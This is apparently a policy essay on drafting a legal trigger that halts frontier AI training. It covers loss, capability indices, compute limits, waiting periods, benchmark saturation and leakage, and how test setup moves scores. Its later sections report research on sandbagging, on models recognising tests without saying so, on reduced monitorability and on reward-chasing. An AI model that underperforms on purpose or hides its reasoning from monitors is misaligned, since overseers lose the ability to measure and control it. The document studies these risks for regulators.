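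Kaplan also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies into heavier reinforcement learning, perhaps on smaller and cheaper base models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training as evidence that stronger pretraining can help. Measured misbehaviour was 3.19 for the weakest base model and 2.67 for the strongest.

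That is thin evidence, as Kaplan partly concedes. The strongest model was also the most aware that it was in a test, so it may have behaved better because it was being watched. There is also a risk on the other side. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the monitoring models to improve too. Nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale, so a drafter choosing which stage of training to restrict has to make a safety judgement before any testing starts.

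Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also track capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test unreleased models.

### Capability scores

An index score taken after training includes the gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that such a score is also harder to push down, because a company would have to make its product worse or lie. That argument works best for models on sale, because a company can keep its strongest model for internal research, where no customer would notice a poor score.

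Capability scores require more judgement from the tester than loss, which needs a text and a formula. People must choose the tasks, tools and settings for a capability test, and the index's makers then decide how to combine the results. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public, according to 凤凰网. The difference in settings may therefore explain part of Claude Fable 5.2's three-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra, 179.4 to 176.4.

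An index score is also only an estimate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts Gemini 3 Pro at 153.99, with a range of 151.54 to 158.38. If the limit were 155, whoever writes the rule would have to specify whether the central figure or one end of the range counts.

Timing is a more basic difficulty with measuring capabilities. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late to contain a dangerous one. MIRI would ideally limit capabilities directly, but chose to limit computation for this reason.

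Using several measures, as Kaplan suggests, avoids relying on any one of them, but a self-executing rule must then state what happens when they disagree. With a limit of 0.89 on loss and another of 140 on the index, GPT-4.5 crosses only the loss limit and o3 crosses only the index limit. Both models stop if crossing either limit is enough, and neither stops if a halt requires crossing both. Evaluators could instead form an overall view from all the figures, which is a reasonable way to assess risk, but the halt would no longer be self-executing.

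### Counting computation

Counting the arithmetic operations in a training run avoids most of the problems of testing. MIRI's example treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Developers can estimate the count before a run starts, so they should not cross the limit by accident, and inspectors can check the count by monitoring the chips.

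This leaves much less for a tester to decide, but whoever sets the number still has to use judgement. MIRI admits that nobody knows how many operations a dangerous AI would take, so it deliberately picks a limit far below today's frontier. The treaty would also allow exemptions for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, and somebody would have to decide which projects qualify.

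The number also goes out of date. MIRI cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the true rate is faster. At the threefold rate, a level of capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years.

A fixed compute threshold gets looser every year unless someone keeps lowering it, and this has already affected US state laws. California and New York use 10²⁶ operations to identify frontier models, but 凤凰网 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. An official who can put off lowering the threshold can keep a halt from ever happening.

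Limits on single training runs also leave algorithm research unrestricted. Stein-Perlman objected that if a rule restricts only the models a company trains, the company can keep discovering better algorithms and use them all once the restriction ends. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports a similar point from Anthropic, that labs under a pretraining limit could use the wait to find better ways to train.

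*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's computation that goes into making AI more capable. In its illustration, this capabilities work takes 66% of the total without pacing. With pacing, it takes 20% and serving customers takes 51%. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and what data it used, and convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and staff would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

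Deciding which computation counts as capabilities work requires the most judgement. Dean and Larsen first define it as anything with "any positive capabilities effects", including work that also improves safety. But their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capabilities. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, and argue that the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can get large capability gains out of the exempt category.

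Suppose a safety team studying why a model lies finds a fault in the training data, and fixing it also makes the model better at mathematics. This is capabilities work under the first definition, but under the second it depends on what "minimal" means, and the team could not have known the answer when it started. Dean and Larsen devote a supplement to this boundary, and Westover and Sheffield have also tried to define "capabilities activities". Someone will have to interpret any such definition as research methods change, just as with the words "model" and "training" in the sample clause.

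Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even then, but this is an estimate for a system nobody has built. If the 6% is a share of all computation, a company with an allowance of 20% could be using 26%, almost a third more than the rule permits.

They would also have companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 exempt projects, drawn at random in proportion to the computation each uses. If a tenth of the exempt computation were really capabilities work, the sample would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If the share were a fiftieth, the chance would drop to about 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was capabilities work.

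One of Lifland and colleagues' August 2026 options avoids part of the sorting problem. It would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computation on serving customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. A company would have to publish all the code and results from its safety research, with limited exceptions, so it would have little reason to hide valuable capabilities work there, where rivals could read it. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether the safety research was genuine. They could check whether the company had published its code, which is much easier than checking whether a project makes AI more capable.

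Someone would still have to rule on the exceptions, and the government would use capability measurements to adjust the percentages. But regulators could make those adjustments openly and in advance, without having to rule on one company's model while its training is on hold. The simplest of the group's options, a temporary pause, could require companies to use all their computation to serve customers. That would need very little sorting, but it would also stop the safety research.

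### Waiting periods

A waiting period seems simple to measure because it only requires counting days. At the end of November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and that the delay could grow, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and to allow time for tests. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested letting companies use a model for AI research only after a much longer wait, perhaps nine months from the end of its training.

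For either rule, someone must decide when training ended. If the clock starts after pretraining, and reinforcement learning then takes a month, the 14 days will be over before the finished model exists. If the clock starts when the company declares the model finished, engineers may already have been using checkpoints for weeks. Someone must also decide whether small updates restart the wait. If each update restarted it for every copy, a company that adjusts its model every week could never use it. If updates never restarted it, the company could complete the wait with a modest model and then train that model into a much stronger one.

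Someone must also decide which models the rule covers. Anthropic's rule applies to frontier models, and showing that a model advances the frontier requires a measurement. In August 2026, an internal Anthropic model scored 175.8 on the company's index, while Fable 5.1, released that month, scored 174.6. The 1.2-point gap is much smaller than the range Epoch AI gave for Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone applying the rule that month could have defended either answer about whether the internal model advanced the frontier. A specialised model might also score lower overall and still be better at AI research.

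If "frontier" means the best model in the industry, a company needs to know how good its rivals' secret models are. Anthropic had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased November model, according to 凤凰网. If "frontier" means the company's own best model, a company far behind the leader must wait to use its best model, while the leader can immediately use a second model slightly weaker than its own best.

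Finally, it is unclear what the company may do during the wait. The wait is presumably meant for testing the new model's safety. Letting the model repair the software that runs the tests is harder to classify, because the same software may run capabilities research. Anthropic's commitment is voluntary, so for now the company can settle all of these questions itself.

A law could remove the first two sets of doubts by requiring a 14-day wait after the last change to the weights of every version of every large model before anyone used it for research. A company that trained continuously would always be using copies at least 14 days old for research. The rule would delay some weak models for no benefit, but an inspector could enforce the dates from a log, without having to judge which model was the best or when its training was really over.

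## Freezing or revising the test suite

If the drafters of the sample clause keep a test score as their trigger, they must decide whether anyone may change the 100 tasks while the law is in force. A fixed suite eventually stops being useful, as recent benchmarks have within a year or two. But anyone allowed to revise the suite can change which models have to stop without amending the law.

### How a frozen suite wears out

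Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems whose hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The revised tier has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so that score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* at one point gave a 4% chance to a best score of 90% or more by the end of 2026.

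A benchmark is saturated when strong models get nearly everything right and the score no longer separates them. A halt triggered by a benchmark has problems well before that. Under the sample clause, the first model to reach 60% must stop, as the drafters intended. Suppose the certifier then accepts the company's safeguards and lifts the halt. Every later frontier model will also score above 60% on its first test, and after a while so will small, cheap models. Once every model sets off the trigger, the halt's effect depends on when the certifier lifts it.

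Faulty tasks can have the opposite effect and put a threshold out of reach. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 86.4%, and since 2024 all frontier models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can get much above 93% without cheating. A law that set its threshold at 95% on MMLU would not have halted any developer that didn't cheat.

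FrontierMath had more errors than that. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the correction in June dealt with errors in 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. GPT-5.2 scored 17% on the old Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and 32% on the corrected one, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*. If the legal limit had been 25%, the model would have been under it for six months and then over it because of the correction. Some of the rise may be due to chance, since Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved a different set of six problems in each of two runs.

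Leaked tasks push scores up instead. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models fresh from pretraining). It gave each one some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the same test, in order and with the official solutions, and even copied a misspelling of "example". By this check, 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, had leaked into that model, against 9% for DeepSeek's. The check counts only complete, exact matches, so a low figure does not show that a model is free of leaked problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that deleting exact copies from the training data leaves paraphrases, online discussions and synthetic data that can still point to the answer.

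*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* corrects for leaks by marking every leaked task wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks drops from 85.2% to 68.6%, which takes it from first to last of the four models. That is a reasonable lower estimate, but a model may have memorised a task that it could have solved anyway. A certifier would have to choose a correction. Suppose a model solves 64 tasks under the sample clause, and eight of those had leaked. If the certifier ignores the leak, the score is 64%. If leaked tasks count as wrong, it is 56%. If the certifier drops them from the suite, the model has solved 56 of 92, or 60.9%, and must stop.

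Leaks and faulty tasks also make each other worse. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the suite's 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole suite, had serious faults. In one, the automatic checker required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a model that fixed the bug would usually fail unless it had seen the original solution. Every frontier model OpenAI examined had seen some of the tasks or solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting the score 18 months after publishing the suite, but a law that named the suite would still require its use.

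Even a clean, correct suite can become a poor proxy for the danger it was meant to represent. Lee notes that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check, and expects a growing gap between the capabilities we can measure and the ones we care about. Drafters who worried about AI research in 2025 might have picked a suite of hard mathematics problems as a proxy. If the worry is now a model that can run a research project for weeks, the old suite still produces a score, but that score is weak evidence of whether a model can do this. Replacing the suite is also expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to find out how long its tasks take people, so Lee puts the cost of timing one 160-hour task at $8,000 or more.

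### How a revision moves the threshold

Editing a test suite changes what a given score means. If training halts at 60% and a model solves 62 of 100 tasks, replacing ten of those it solved with ten it cannot solve lowers its score to 52%, and training continues. Maintainers can cause this without intending to. MaxxBench consists of 89 familiar coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, designed to test whether AI agents can adapt. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between the original and altered tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% on the originals and 68.0% on the altered versions. A maintainer who made the same changes to defeat memorisation would have moved that model from well above a 75% limit to well below it.

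With a capability index this is harder to notice, because its makers routinely add benchmarks and recalculate the scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its index score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the first and from 25% to 72% on the second.

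Nobody observes C, D or α. Epoch AI has only the scores, and it looks for the values that best fit all of them at once. An invented example shows what follows. Benchmark A has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and model X scores 60% on it. Turning the formula round gives

C = D + ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) ÷ α = 150 + 0.405 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 154.1

With a legal limit of 153, X must stop training. The index's makers then add benchmark B, which has the same difficulty and slope as the first, and X scores 45% on it. That result alone would put X at 148.0. A single value of C must fit both benchmarks, and the least-squares fit predicts 52.5% on each. This puts X at 151.0, below the limit, so it may continue training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the original index by least squares in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which would give a somewhat different figure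 but the same kind of shift.

X's score can change even if nobody tests it again. The difficulty of benchmark A is an estimate that depends on how other models did on it. If those models do badly on a new benchmark and the fit lowers their capability by two points, the estimated difficulty of A also falls by about two points. X's result on A is still 60%, but that now gives it a score of only 152.1. Epoch AI warns users that values may shift slightly for models whose data have not changed.

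When models score near a limit, a slight change in the scores can change which one is halted. An Epoch AI table from around the end of 2025 put Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and GPT-5.2 at 152.0. The later page for GPT-5.2 reverses the order, with GPT-5.2 at 155 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153. A limit of 153.5 would have stopped Google's model under the old figures and OpenAI's under the new ones. In the meantime, Epoch AI had changed its fitting method and collected new results, and the index had grown from 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper to 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The gap between the two models is well inside the margins of error in both sets of figures, and nobody had done anything improper.

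Someone who wanted to influence the result could do so subtly. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty in effect doubles its weight, although the questions and answers are the same. They also found that several Claude models did better than the index predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Listing the coding benchmark as two would therefore raise Anthropic's models a little relative to Google's, and the change would look like a routine clerical decision.

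The overall trend depends less on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times over, the estimated rate of progress usually stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year on their original scale, with a median of 0.54. An index like this is therefore a good guide to how fast the field is moving, but a halt depends on one model's score on one day. Epoch AI also picks benchmarks for being diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. These criteria suit its purpose but have no particular connection with danger.

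### Static and dynamic incorporation

The same problem arises in statutes that borrow privately written standards, such as electrical codes. Static incorporation adopts one named edition, while dynamic incorporation adopts whichever edition is current when someone applies the law. US federal regulations may use only static incorporation, because the Office of the Federal Register's rules exclude future editions of incorporated material.

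The main objection to the dynamic form is that it delegates lawmaking to unelected people. A Pennsylvania case involved a provision much like the sample clause. Under a 1996 statute, injured workers whose impairment was rated below 50% could lose their status as totally disabled, and with it their claim to benefits without a time limit. Doctors had to measure impairment using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck down the provision because it let a private association change the law's effect by publishing a new edition. The court accepted that legislators may adopt an existing edition. In 2018 they did so, naming a particular printing of the sixth edition, and in the same law they lowered the threshold from 50% to 35%.

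That is a good model for a halt. A threshold means little without a specified edition of the test, so whoever has authority over the threshold should approve the edition at the same time. The delegation objection is, if anything, stronger for AI, because the companies a halt would bind also pay for some of the tests. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

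Static incorporation lets the law go out of date. US workplace-safety regulations still cite some industry standards in editions from the 1960s. This does limited harm with ladders, which have not changed much. But Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in about 14 months, so a legislature that needs two years to amend a statute would always be enforcing a saturated test.

A rule that accepts only revisions that keep the test much the same still leaves room for discretion. The terms of Manifold's market on Tier 4 provided for using an updated version of "comparable difficulty". After the tier was corrected, Epoch AI found higher scores across the board and similar rankings, according to Digital Applied (2026). One could call the corrected tier easier, because models score higher on it, or equally difficult, because the mathematics is just as hard and only the answers had been wrong. Manifold's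 *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* goes further and lets the person who settles the market adjust the scores "as deemed appropriate" if their meaning changes. That wording is fine for a bet in play money, but in a halt law it would let an official pick the score.

### Designs between the two

The simplest middle course is to revise on a schedule. The maintainers might publish a new version every January that takes effect in March. They could no longer time a change to help or hurt a particular model, although they would still choose the new tasks. Drafters must choose the interval, and a year would have been too long for Tier 4. A schedule also delays repairs. If a reviewer finds a wrong answer key in April, testers must keep using it until the following March unless somebody has the power to make urgent corrections. That person then decides what is urgent.

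Anchor tasks carry the threshold over from one version to the next, a method school examiners also use. The maintainers keep 30 of the old tasks, write 70 new ones and test a range of models on all 100. If models that solve 18 of the 30 anchors, or 60%, typically solve 35 of the new tasks, then a score of 60% on the old version corresponds to 53% on the new one, and 53% becomes the threshold. This leaves the judgement to statisticians, who choose the anchors and the conversion method. Their main difficulty is that the anchors are the oldest tasks and so the most likely to have leaked. If weaker models can solve 18 anchors from memory, they will solve fewer than 35 of the new tasks, perhaps 25, and the threshold will come out at 43%. Models would then have to stop earlier than the drafters intended.

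Running two suites in parallel avoids the conversion, at twice the cost. Every model takes both versions, so people can compare the results directly. But the versions will sometimes disagree, as when GPT-5.2's two Tier 4 scores fall on opposite sides of a 25% limit, and the certifier will decide which version prevails unless the drafters have already done so. It seems better to give only one suite legal effect at a time. The new version could run alongside the old one for six months without consequences, so that maintainers find its faults before anything depends on it. Whoever sets the date of the switch would still have some power, but writing the date into the statute would remove most of it.

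To defend against leaks, the maintainers keep some tasks in a reserve that the companies can't see. A model that does much better on the tasks its developer could see has probably learned some of them. Epoch AI does this with FrontierMath. OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 private problems in the old Tier 4, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 25% and 55% for GPT-5.4 Pro. A leak would have produced the opposite pattern, so these results are mildly reassuring about OpenAI. The reserve may contain easier problems, or the gap may be luck, since there are so few problems. Whatever the reason, a limit of 40% would stop GPT-5.4 Pro if only the reserve counted, but not if the whole tier did, since its overall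 score was 38%.

The people who keep a secret reserve of test tasks have a good deal of power, because outsiders cannot check their answer keys. Secrecy probably helped FrontierMath's errors persist for well over a year. A reserve also gets used up, because a developer can see the tasks when testers run a model on its servers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch AI ran one DeepSeek model through another company's servers for this reason. Under a halt, a developer who knew the tasks might even train a model to fail them.

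An expiry date forces lawmakers to revisit the suite, because the version named in the law lapses after, for example, 18 months unless they renew or replace it. The most important choice is what happens if they do neither. If no halt can happen without a valid suite, opponents of a halt need only delay the vote. Supporters of a halt gain from delay if all frontier training must stop until lawmakers adopt a new suite. Keeping the old suite in force until lawmakers act rewards neither side much, but it removes most of the pressure to act. Expiry therefore leaves the decision with politicians, as the delegation objection would require, but brings back the delay and lobbying that an automatic rule was meant to avoid.

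Finally, the law could ban revision while a model is under test. This would prevent revisions like the one Epoch AI made to Tier 4 in January 2026, after finding faults in two problems. It regraded existing answers to one of them. For the other, it corrected the wording, reran the problem only on models that had scored over 10% on the tier, and then adjusted their scores. This was a sensible way to save effort in research, but if the scores could trigger a halt, it would mean that maintainers who already knew them were choosing which models' scores to reopen.

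The ban needs careful wording. Several companies are always testing something, so a freeze that applied during any company's test would never end. The law could instead tie each model to the version of the suite in force when its test began. Two rivals might then face different versions in the same week, and a company could start a test early to keep a version that suited it. Someone would have to decide whether a test had really begun. A tester who discovered impossible tasks halfway through would also have to finish the test with those tasks still in it.

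These devices work better together than alone. A law could name one version and one threshold, and have the next version run in parallel for six months. An expert agency could then adopt the new version and its converted threshold together, on a fixed date and after a public hearing. Each model would keep the version under which its test began. The maintainers would choose the tasks and the agency would accept or reject the whole package, both before knowing which company's model the new version would stop. One draft international agreement similarly lets its agency update the test methods.

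## Running the test

A law that names a version of the suite still leaves the tester many choices. The four-point gap between setups in the sample run was invented, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers measured how most of these choices affect real models.

### Which checkpoint, and when

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 and tried them on cyber ranges, mock computer networks that a model must break into step by step. AISI reported that the first checkpoint could not finish a range called Cooling Tower. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) note in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the newer checkpoint was the first model to finish both of the institute's ranges. Both checkpoints had the same name, so a halt triggered by finishing both ranges would have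 depended on which checkpoint Anthropic sent.

A test can also be run too early to be informative. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, warns that a benchmark may reveal little about an early-stage model before fine-tuning. A company could therefore test honestly at the end of pretraining, get a low score and carry on, because the sample clause doesn't say when the next test is due. Requiring a test after every 10% increase in training computation would prevent the tester from choosing the date.

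Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives another reason to test repeatedly. Apollo argues that signs of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, might appear midway through training and disappear from view before the final checkpoint. Apollo is very uncertain about this, and nobody has yet seen such a model emerge in practice. But tests during training needn't delay a release, because they can run while training continues.

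### Tools and prompts

Many suites test a model as an agent that takes a long series of steps on a computer. The software around the model, called its harness, gives it instructions and tools and trims the record of earlier steps when it gets long. Epoch AI reports that changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified, the coding suite that OpenAI audited, by up to 11 percentage points, and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on a related suite, SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code.

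Some of these gaps are probably due to chance, since most studies ran each combination only once. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in three popular harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On a large set of coding tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than five points in eight of 12 comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many results as rerunning the same one.

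A halt applies to one model at a time, though, so the exceptions matter. One Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in a harness called OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode does not continue answers that hit a length limit. A tester who used OpenCode for every company would treat them all alike but still understate that model's ability. Liu and Han also cite a harness that scored 19.1% when testers connected it to the benchmark with minimal software and 73.4% with the full version. A certifier who saw only the lower score might not realise anything was wrong.

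How the harness manages the model's working memory can also affect the result. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time and changed only how the harness shortened older material and responded when work stalled. The model went from solving 43 of 169 tasks to solving 72. The frontier models that McFadyen and colleagues tested can hold at least ten times as much, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary test.

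### Computing time and attempts

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps on five benchmarks and averaged the gains over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual cap (tokens) | Raised cap | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
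| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so it amounts to solving one or two more of them. The usual caps were already generous on the coding suites, while extra computation hardly helped on HealthBench. A tester therefore can't apply the same correction to every suite.

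Cybersecurity tests are especially sensitive to the token cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that models solved about 8% of its narrower cyber tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens also increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to 14, measured by how long the work would take a skilled person.

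In earlier cyber tests, AISI found that each doubling of the token cap added roughly the same number of points. Suppose a model under the sample clause scores 54% with a million tokens per task and gains two points per doubling. At four million tokens it scores 58% and training may continue, but at eight million it scores 60% and training must stop. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget by raising the cap until a model stops solving more tasks. This is sensible, but each doubling also doubles the maximum cost, and somebody must judge when scores have levelled off. The cap would also need regular review, because newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones.

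Extra attempts can matter even more. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If a model had a 30% chance of solving each task in a suite on any one attempt, it would score about 30% or about 66%, depending on whether the tester counted one attempt or the best of three.

The tester must also decide whether to tell the model that an answer was wrong before it tries again. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions in a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger cap added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 when it was not. The realistic choice depends on the danger being tested. A hacker finds out at once whether a break-in has worked, but someone following instructions for a biological weapon may not discover a mistake for weeks,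 if ever.

### Refusals and effort

A model may refuse a task it can do, particularly if the task looks dangerous. Terminal-Bench lists refusals among the main remaining errors in version 4.0 of its suite. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating refusals from inability, but the tester must then decide how to score the refusals. Suppose a model refuses 10 of 100 tasks and solves 55 of the other 90. Its score is 55% if refusals count as failures and 61% if the tester drops them. A tester who drops them assumes that the model would do equally well on the tasks it refused, which may be the hardest or the most relevant to the halt.

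Testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual safety training, can avoid the problem, but it requires the developer's cooperation. The tested model also differs slightly from the one the company will sell, so the certifier would have to accept that both count as the same model.

Someone also has to decide when to stop looking for a better setup, and that decision could greatly affect the score. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple tools and prompts, and 87% with the most refined ones. The 33-point gap is only a forecast, but it is much larger than most measured effects of changing one setting.

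One developer's safety framework ties testing effort to the resources of the people who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it 75% on this point and asked for more detail about those resources. Without it, the tester has to decide whether the imagined attacker is a student with a laptop or a government with a data centre.

### One model on both sides of 60%

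Liu and Han's results include a real model that would fall on both sides of the sample clause's threshold. They ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash twice in each harness on the 45 hardest tasks:

| Harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 21 solved (46.7%) | 20 solved (44.4%) |
| Claude Code | 24 solved (53.3%) | 23 solved (51.1%) |
| OpenCode | 27 solved (60.0%) | 27 solved (60.0%) |

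The harness mini-SWE-agent has one tool, for typing commands, and doesn't manage the model's memory. OpenCode adds tools for finding and editing files, longer instructions and automatic summaries of earlier work. With so few tasks, chance may explain part of the gap between them, and on the suite's easier tasks they scored within two points of each other. But a suite written to trigger a halt would consist mostly of hard tasks.

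The sample clause covers "any model that scores 60% or more". Read literally, it applies to this model, which scored 60%, even though it scored lower in other tests. But the clause doesn't require anyone to try a better harness. A company that tested only with mini-SWE-agent would never see the 60% and could truthfully report a score in the forties.

The choice of test setup should depend on the purpose of the halt. If lawmakers fear that AI will speed up research inside the company, the test should use the best setup the company's own researchers have. If they fear misuse by outsiders, the setup should instead reflect the resources attackers are likely to have. The weakest convenient setup suits neither purpose. The clause could require a minimum setup, allow stronger ones and count the highest valid score, but someone would then have to decide which scores are valid.

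### Models that recognise a test

A better setup does not help if the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately underperforms on the test. To do this without instructions, a model would normally have to recognise that it was being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

Models are getting better at recognising tests, but their written reasoning is a poor guide to how often they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A tester who only searched the transcripts for such mentions would have concluded that awareness was falling. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports very few such mentions and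 describes it as likely that models are sometimes aware of a test without revealing it.

It is less clear how much this awareness changes what models do, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. One group found that written awareness had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight models. Another found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often, and a third found that models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being tested. Most of this work concerns how safely models behave, so it is only indirect evidence about capability scores, although extra refusals would lower those too.

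The law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (January 2026) reports that AISI found models can sandbag when told to, but had no evidence of them doing so spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring because, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) points out, detection methods are still underdeveloped. That paper tried a method psychologists use to catch people who fake memory loss. Someone who knows nothing gets about 25% right on a multiple-choice test with four options, so anyone who scores far below that must know the answers and be avoiding them. But small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead, so the method does not transfer well.

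A developer could also train a model to fail. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) set up a contest in which one team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones. For a halt, this danger is more pressing than a model hiding its abilities on its own, because a company facing a halt would certainly have a reason to hide them, while it is uncertain whether a model would.

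Barring leaks and cheating, a high score shows that the model can do the tasks, but a low score shows only that it didn't do them in that setup. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how testers elicited the capability is a claim about a test configuration. Before anyone relies on a score of 57, somebody must judge whether refusals, a low token cap, a faulty harness or sandbagging could have lowered it.

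The sample clause gives nobody that task, and it doesn't say what happens if the test is invalid. If an invalid test counts as no score, training continues and the company gains from a bad test. The clause could instead forbid further training until the company has a valid result. The company would then want a good test, but whoever judged validity could stop training by rejecting the test, without finding that the model had reached 60%.

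### When the setup itself fails

In 2026 Anthropic found that some of its cybersecurity tests had given models access to the real internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular, in which the model had to break into a mock machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described this as a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

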